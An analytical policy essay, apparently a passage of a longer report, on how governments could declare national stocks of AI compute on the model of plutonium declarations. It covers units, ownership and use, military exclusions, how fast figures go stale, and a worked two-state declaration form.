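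*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each. A public database of open sources scores highest for feasibility, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by AI companies comes next. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre score lowest, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. The study does not cover the plutonium guidelines, because they are not a safeguards tool.

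Other specialists reject the nuclear comparison. Krawec writes that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" because the two fields differ in technology, in how enforceable the rules would be and in the role of states. Krawec cites a 2024 article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn whose title calls nuclear non-proliferation "the wrong framework" for AI governance. The objection about enforcement applies more to a new inspectorate than to voluntary declarations. The differences in technology matter for any declaration, because they affect what a government should count and how long the count stays useful.

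### Kilograms and chips

A kilogram of plutonium is the same amount in every country's declaration, even if its isotopic composition varies. AI chips differ far more, because some have much more computing power than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its *Data Insights* series that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A government that counted only chips would have missed part of the increase in computing power.

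Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after a widely sold Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which leaves out other properties that affect performance. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) also considers memory and communication between chips, which matter for inference (running a finished model).

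The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A government could choose whichever measure suited it. The safest solution is to declare the number of each model of chip, so that readers can convert the counts to the measure they prefer.

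Compute also has no accepted equivalent of the significant quantity. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the threshold is less than a millionth of the total. The significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is about one part in 47,000 of the world's declared stock. A cluster of 16 chips is nowhere near as dangerous as a bomb, but a national total would be useless for finding a cluster that small.

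### Location, ownership and use

Like a plutonium declaration, a compute declaration has to separate custody from ownership, but it also has to show who uses the chips. Japan cannot use plutonium stored in France until it is shipped home, whereas a company can use chips on another continent over a network.

A declaration of the AI chips inside China would miss the computing that Chinese companies do abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models there on Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025) wrote that the Malaysian government was checking reports that a Chinese company was circumventing US export controls in this way. But according to Epoch AI, US controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions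 checks.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. The site contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and a declaration by ownership would assign all of them to xAI.

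Ownership can be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes how Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025. The company's ownership is complex, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A government filling in a line for "foreign-owned" chips would have to decide how far to trace their ownership.

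Most AI compute belongs to a few private companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the US government could obtain most of the world figure by asking these five. But they may treat their figures as commercial secrets, the objection that kept highly enriched uranium out of the plutonium guidelines in 1997. Declaring only a national total would hide each company's figure if several companies contributed to it, but would reveal the owner's figure in a country with one large data centre.

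Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The 72% measures location, unlike the five companies' similar 71% share, which includes their data centres abroad.

### Civil and military chips

The plutonium guidelines leave out military material, which is possible to separate because a warhead component remains one until someone takes it apart. The same boundary is harder to draw for chips, since one chip can serve advertisements in the morning and run weapons research in the afternoon. Meta uses its chips both to run its recommendation systems and to train its AI models, and a commercial cloud company may have a defence ministry among its customers.

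Declarations would therefore have to separate civil from military compute by building. A government could leave out data centres that its military or intelligence agencies run or reserve for themselves, and count everything else. It should state that it has left them out, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether it has no military data centres or has omitted them. Chips can also move quickly between the two categories. A government that requisitioned a commercial data centre could remove it from the next declaration, and without figures for additions and removals, readers would see only that the total was lower than expected.

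Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that even military data centres could eventually take part. Secure devices attached to the chips would produce short, verifiable statements that a training run had followed the rules, and nothing else would leave the site. They acknowledge that the statements would provide no information about data centres without the devices, including secret ones.

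### Existing records and outside evidence

Counting chips should be easier than measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where some of the material sticks to pipes and some decays into another element. Auditors can count chips the way staff count sealed cans in a plutonium store. If a company's records show 10,000 chips and an auditor finds 9,900, someone has moved, sold or miscounted the other 100.

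No national account brings company records together, and sellers' accounts cannot substitute for one. Nvidia reported $115.3 billion of data centre revenue for its 2025 fiscal year, of which $102.3 billion came from compute, but it does not consistently break down sales by chip. Epoch AI has to estimate the mix of chips sold from prices and the company's comments on its earnings. Belfield's registry would provide the missing detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further, with firms documenting each transfer along the supply chain and inspectors auditing inventories at chip factories.

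Customs records already allow a rough comparison between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 0.5% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Records of seized or diverted chips are even less complete, and C4ADS says its count from six months of government records is almost certainly too low.

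Outsiders can also look at the data centres themselves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's compute. The sites in China include a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, whose estimated capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Compute can also be estimated from power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rented had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion depends on which Nvidia chips OpenAI probably added each year and how much power each chip uses. Power capacity alone would understate growth, because OpenAI's roughly tripled in 2025 while its compute more than quadrupled.

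Outsiders know more about AI compute than about China's civil plutonium. They can add up world chip sales and see many of the buildings that house the chips. They know much less about who is using the chips, what is inside military sites, and the 56% of compute that Epoch AI has not yet matched to a site. A declaration would add the most information in these areas, but a false one would also be hardest to detect there.

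### How quickly a figure goes out of date

The International Panel on Fissile Materials summarised the plutonium declarations for the end of 2024 in March 2026, when the figures were 14 months old. This hardly mattered. The declared total had grown by about 5 tonnes during 2024, or 1.3%. If *g* is the factor by which a stock grows in a year, then:

actual stock = declared stock × *g*^(age in months ÷ 12)

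With plutonium stocks growing 1.3% a year, the real total after 14 months was probably about 1.5% higher than the declared one, a difference of nearly 6 tonnes. That is a lot of plutonium, but not enough to change anyone's view of which countries hold large stocks.

For compute, the best current estimate of *g* is Li's 2.6. The same delay gives:

2.6^(14/12) = about 3.0

A declaration 14 months old would therefore cover only a third of the compute that now exists. That fraction depends on the growth rate. If the stock tripled in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, it would be 3.6 times the declared amount after 14 months.

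This rate is easily confused with another Epoch AI estimate, which measures growth in chip sales rather than in the stock. Juniewicz and You find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two rates are close at present but can diverge. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, companies added about 13.3 million that year. If they had added the same amount in 2026, sales would not have grown, but the stock would still have risen by two-thirds.

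Li's figure is also based on chips sold, some of which are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The 2.6-fold rate is therefore only an estimate for installed compute, though it is the nearest one available.

| Age of the declared figure | Actual plutonium, compared with declared | Actual compute, compared with declared |
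|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% more | 1.3 times as much |
| 6 months | 0.6% more | 1.6 times as much |
| 9 months | 1.0% more | 2.0 times as much |
| 14 months | 1.5% more | 3.0 times as much |
| 20 months | 2.2% more | 4.9 times as much |

A compute figure would have to be less than six days old to be as accurate as a 14-month-old plutonium figure. No government could publish that fast, so readers would have to update old figures with an assumed growth rate. This works for the world total but may fail for a single country. If a country's stock grew fourfold in a year, roughly as OpenAI's did, updating its 14-month-old figure at the world rate of 2.6-fold a year would give an estimate that was too low by a factor of about 1.7.

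### A model form for two states

The form below adapts Annex B to compute, using invented figures. State A is home to large cloud companies, and State B mainly hosts data centres that those companies own. Both states report every quarter, rounding to the nearest 10,000 H100-equivalents and writing "less than 5,000" for smaller amounts.

| Compute on 31 December (thousand H100-equivalents) | State A | State B |
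|---|---|---|
| Line 1: operating in data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 4,200 | 620 |
| Line 2: operating in smaller data centres | 500 | 90 |
| Line 3: delivered but not yet operating | 900 | 160 |
| Line 4: held elsewhere, for example by dealers | 50 | less than 5 |
| **Total of lines 1 to 4** | **5,650** | **870** |
| Total on 30 September | 4,450 | 680 |
| Received since then | 1,230 | 200 |
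| Exported, scrapped or otherwise removed since then | 30 | 10 |
| Note (i): foreign-owned, included above | 40 (State B) | 480 (State A) |
| Note (ii): owned by the state's companies in other countries or on the way there, not included above | 560 (State B) | 40 (State A) |
| Note (iii): foreign-owned and on the way to the state, not included above | 0 | 50 (State A) |
| Note (iv): included above, but used mainly from abroad | 310 (State B) | not reported |
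| Note (v): in other countries, but used mainly by the state's own companies and agencies | 200 (State B) | 300 (State A) |
| Military data centres | left out | not reported |
| Number of chips in lines 1 to 4 (thousands) | 2,600 | 580 |

Readers can use the lines for additions and removals to check a state's total, which the plutonium forms don't allow. State A started with 4,450, added 1,230 and removed 30, which gives its declared total of 5,650. Dividing each state's total by its number of chips shows that State B's chips are less powerful on average, at 1.5 H100-equivalents each compared with almost 2.2 in State A. A second page could list the chips by model.

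Because the notes name the other country, readers can compare the two declarations directly. State A says its companies own 560,000 H100-equivalents in State B or on the way there. State B reports 480,000 on its territory and 50,000 in transit:

560,000 − (480,000 + 50,000) = 30,000

Rounding could explain at most 15,000 of the 30,000 chips in the gap, so at least half need another explanation. State B may have counted some leased chips as its own, or State A's companies may have sold chips without updating their records. Someone may also have diverted a shipment to a third country. Officials cannot determine which explanation is right from the check alone, but they can learn from it whom to ask and roughly how many chips to ask about. At 2025 prices, 30,000 H100s would be worth more than $900 million.

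The figures for use agree better. State B says it uses 300,000 H100-equivalents in State A, which reports 310,000, and rounding could account for the difference. The reverse comparison is impossible, because State B has not reported how much of its compute foreigners use. State A's declaration gives 200,000, and with that figure State B has three quite different totals:

- by ownership: 870,000 + 40,000 − 480,000 = 430,000
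- by location: 870,000
- by use: 870,000 + 300,000 − 200,000 = 970,000

A rival could quote the highest figure to argue that State B was a threat, and State B could quote the lowest to argue otherwise. China and Japan could do the same with the different totals for Japan's plutonium. With all the entries on one page, readers can at least see where both numbers come from.

As with plutonium, two declared figures can match because they come from the same source. A cloud company based in State A might supply the number for both declarations, through its head office and through its subsidiary in State B. The check would be stronger if State B took its figure from customs records or the data centre operators.

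### Rules the plutonium record suggests

The plutonium guidelines set a common date for the figures but no deadline for publishing them. Russia's first figures were for July instead of December. This made little difference for plutonium, but at current growth rates, a compute figure for December would be about 1.6 times the figure for July. Companies would have to cooperate to report for a common date, since some do not close their books at the end of the calendar year. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January.

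A common date would achieve little without frequent reports and a deadline. If governments published quarterly figures within six weeks, the actual stock would be about 13% above the declared one on the day of publication and about 43% above it just before the next declaration. If they met the same deadline but reported only once a year, the actual stock would be 2.9 times the declared one just before the next declaration.

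Quarterly reports may be too much to expect from governments. The United States has sometimes taken 20 months to publish a few lines about a plutonium stock that hardly changes. More frequent reporting does have some precedent. Krawec notes that states can use the IAEA's voluntary scheme to report quarterly or monthly what they are formally required to report only once a year. A compute scheme would probably work only if companies had to send their figures to the government automatically, which would require domestic law even if the international arrangement remained voluntary.

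Adding an explicit "not reported" entry to AI compute declarations would take little effort. Belgium's early plutonium declarations left a line blank, and readers could not tell what the blank meant. A form that required an entry in every box would have removed that ambiguity, though it would not have produced the number. The drawback is that some governments might withhold figures more often if they had an accepted way to do so than if they had to leave a blank. Requiring a reason, such as military secrecy or lack of data, would limit this a little.

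The record also favours a rule on withdrawal, because China stopped declaring its plutonium without giving notice and still counts as a participant. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, and they point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. At current rates, a country's compute would grow 2.6-fold in twelve months and by about 27% in 90 days. A participant in a voluntary scheme could ignore either notice requirement. It would be more practical for the scheme to list a government as suspended if it missed two deadlines in a row, until it reported again. This rule would not have made China publish, but it would have officially dated the lapse, and China would have had to either explain itself or accept being listed as suspended.

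A system for declaring AI compute needs someone to record which declarations are missing. The IAEA circulates plutonium declarations without doing this, so the International Panel on Fissile Materials does it informally. For compute, a small secretariat could publish declarations as they arrive, note gaps and list entries that do not match, without judging whether any figure is true. The same checks on plutonium declarations would have caught Germany's blank notes, but not the 640 kg missing from Japan's declaration.

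Finding a host for the secretariat would be harder than defining its work. Krawec suggests placing a research initiative on verification within the Global Partnership for AI, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but China is not an OECD member and might not accept its help. Independent researchers could begin the work without any government's permission. Epoch AI already publishes an open database of chip imports, built from customs and production data, which contains most of what the secretariat would need for comparison.

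### Would unchecked declarations do harm?

The two main objections to unverified compute declarations are that they may create false confidence and that they may help an enemy choose targets.

False confidence is a serious risk even when declarations are truthful. A truthful declaration that is 14 months old leaves out two-thirds of the present stock of AI compute. It would mislead a government that relied on it more than a plutonium declaration in which Britain had concealed half its stock. Governments could lie most easily about military data centres and how compute is used, where outsiders have the least evidence. A government could also build its most sensitive data centre in secret and declare everything else accurately.

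For the rest, outside evidence provides some protection. If a country declared half the compute that its chip imports implied, analysts would notice. They can check a compute figure more easily than Russia's figure of 66.1 tonnes of plutonium. But for the same reason, a national total alone would tell them little new about a country with well-documented imports, so the case for declarations depends largely on the notes about ownership and use.

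The danger of revealing targets depends on how much detail governments publish. Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of anyone building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and a published list of data centres would make that easier. But the model form contains only national totals, as the plutonium forms do. Many of the largest data centres are also visible from space and already appear in public databases. Publishing locations would mainly expose sites that outsiders have not found, and governments could disclose those confidentially, as Scher and colleagues propose for the United States and China.

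Even a total can reveal weakness. South Asian Voices, a website on security in the region, argues that Pakistan would not report surplus military plutonium because doing so would compromise secrecy, "deliberate ambiguity" and deterrence. A country with little compute might similarly prefer rivals to overestimate how much it has. China, with about a tenth of the compute installed since 2022, may have less to gain from an official comparison than the United States does. But outsiders have already published their own comparison, so silence conceals less than it would if nobody could estimate the stock.

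Supporters reply that an unchecked declaration gives later inspectors a baseline. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), writes that many people consider declarations of weapon-usable material an important confidence-building measure and a possible step towards reductions. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for AI chips. They recommend that governments share information voluntarily and gather intelligence in advance, because each side would need to trust that the other had not hidden clusters before an agreement took effect. Baker and colleagues also start the search for undeclared compute from a declaration, because inspectors need to know what a state claims to have before they can find anything missing.

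However, the baseline would quickly go out of date. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and an inspector could still look for material that a state declared in the 1990s. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's stock will make up only about 15% of the total in two years, even if nobody scraps a chip. This growth also means that it is not too late for governments to start. Epoch AI notes that two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock, so a state that began keeping good records now would soon have an account of most of its chips.

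For later inspections, records of individual chips would be more useful than published totals. An inspector in 2030 could use a 2026 list of serial numbers, buyers and locations to identify which chips were missing, which would be impossible with only a total. Governments could require companies to keep such lists now, with only the totals published and the details kept confidential until governments agreed on inspections.

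The prospect of inspections would affect what governments declared beforehand. A state that expected to have to give up chips under a later treaty would have a reason to understate its stock, while one that expected a quota based on past holdings would have a reason to exaggerate it. Purchase records kept by companies from the beginning would make both harder, because a government changing its total would also have to falsify the accounts of the companies that sold, imported and installed the chips.
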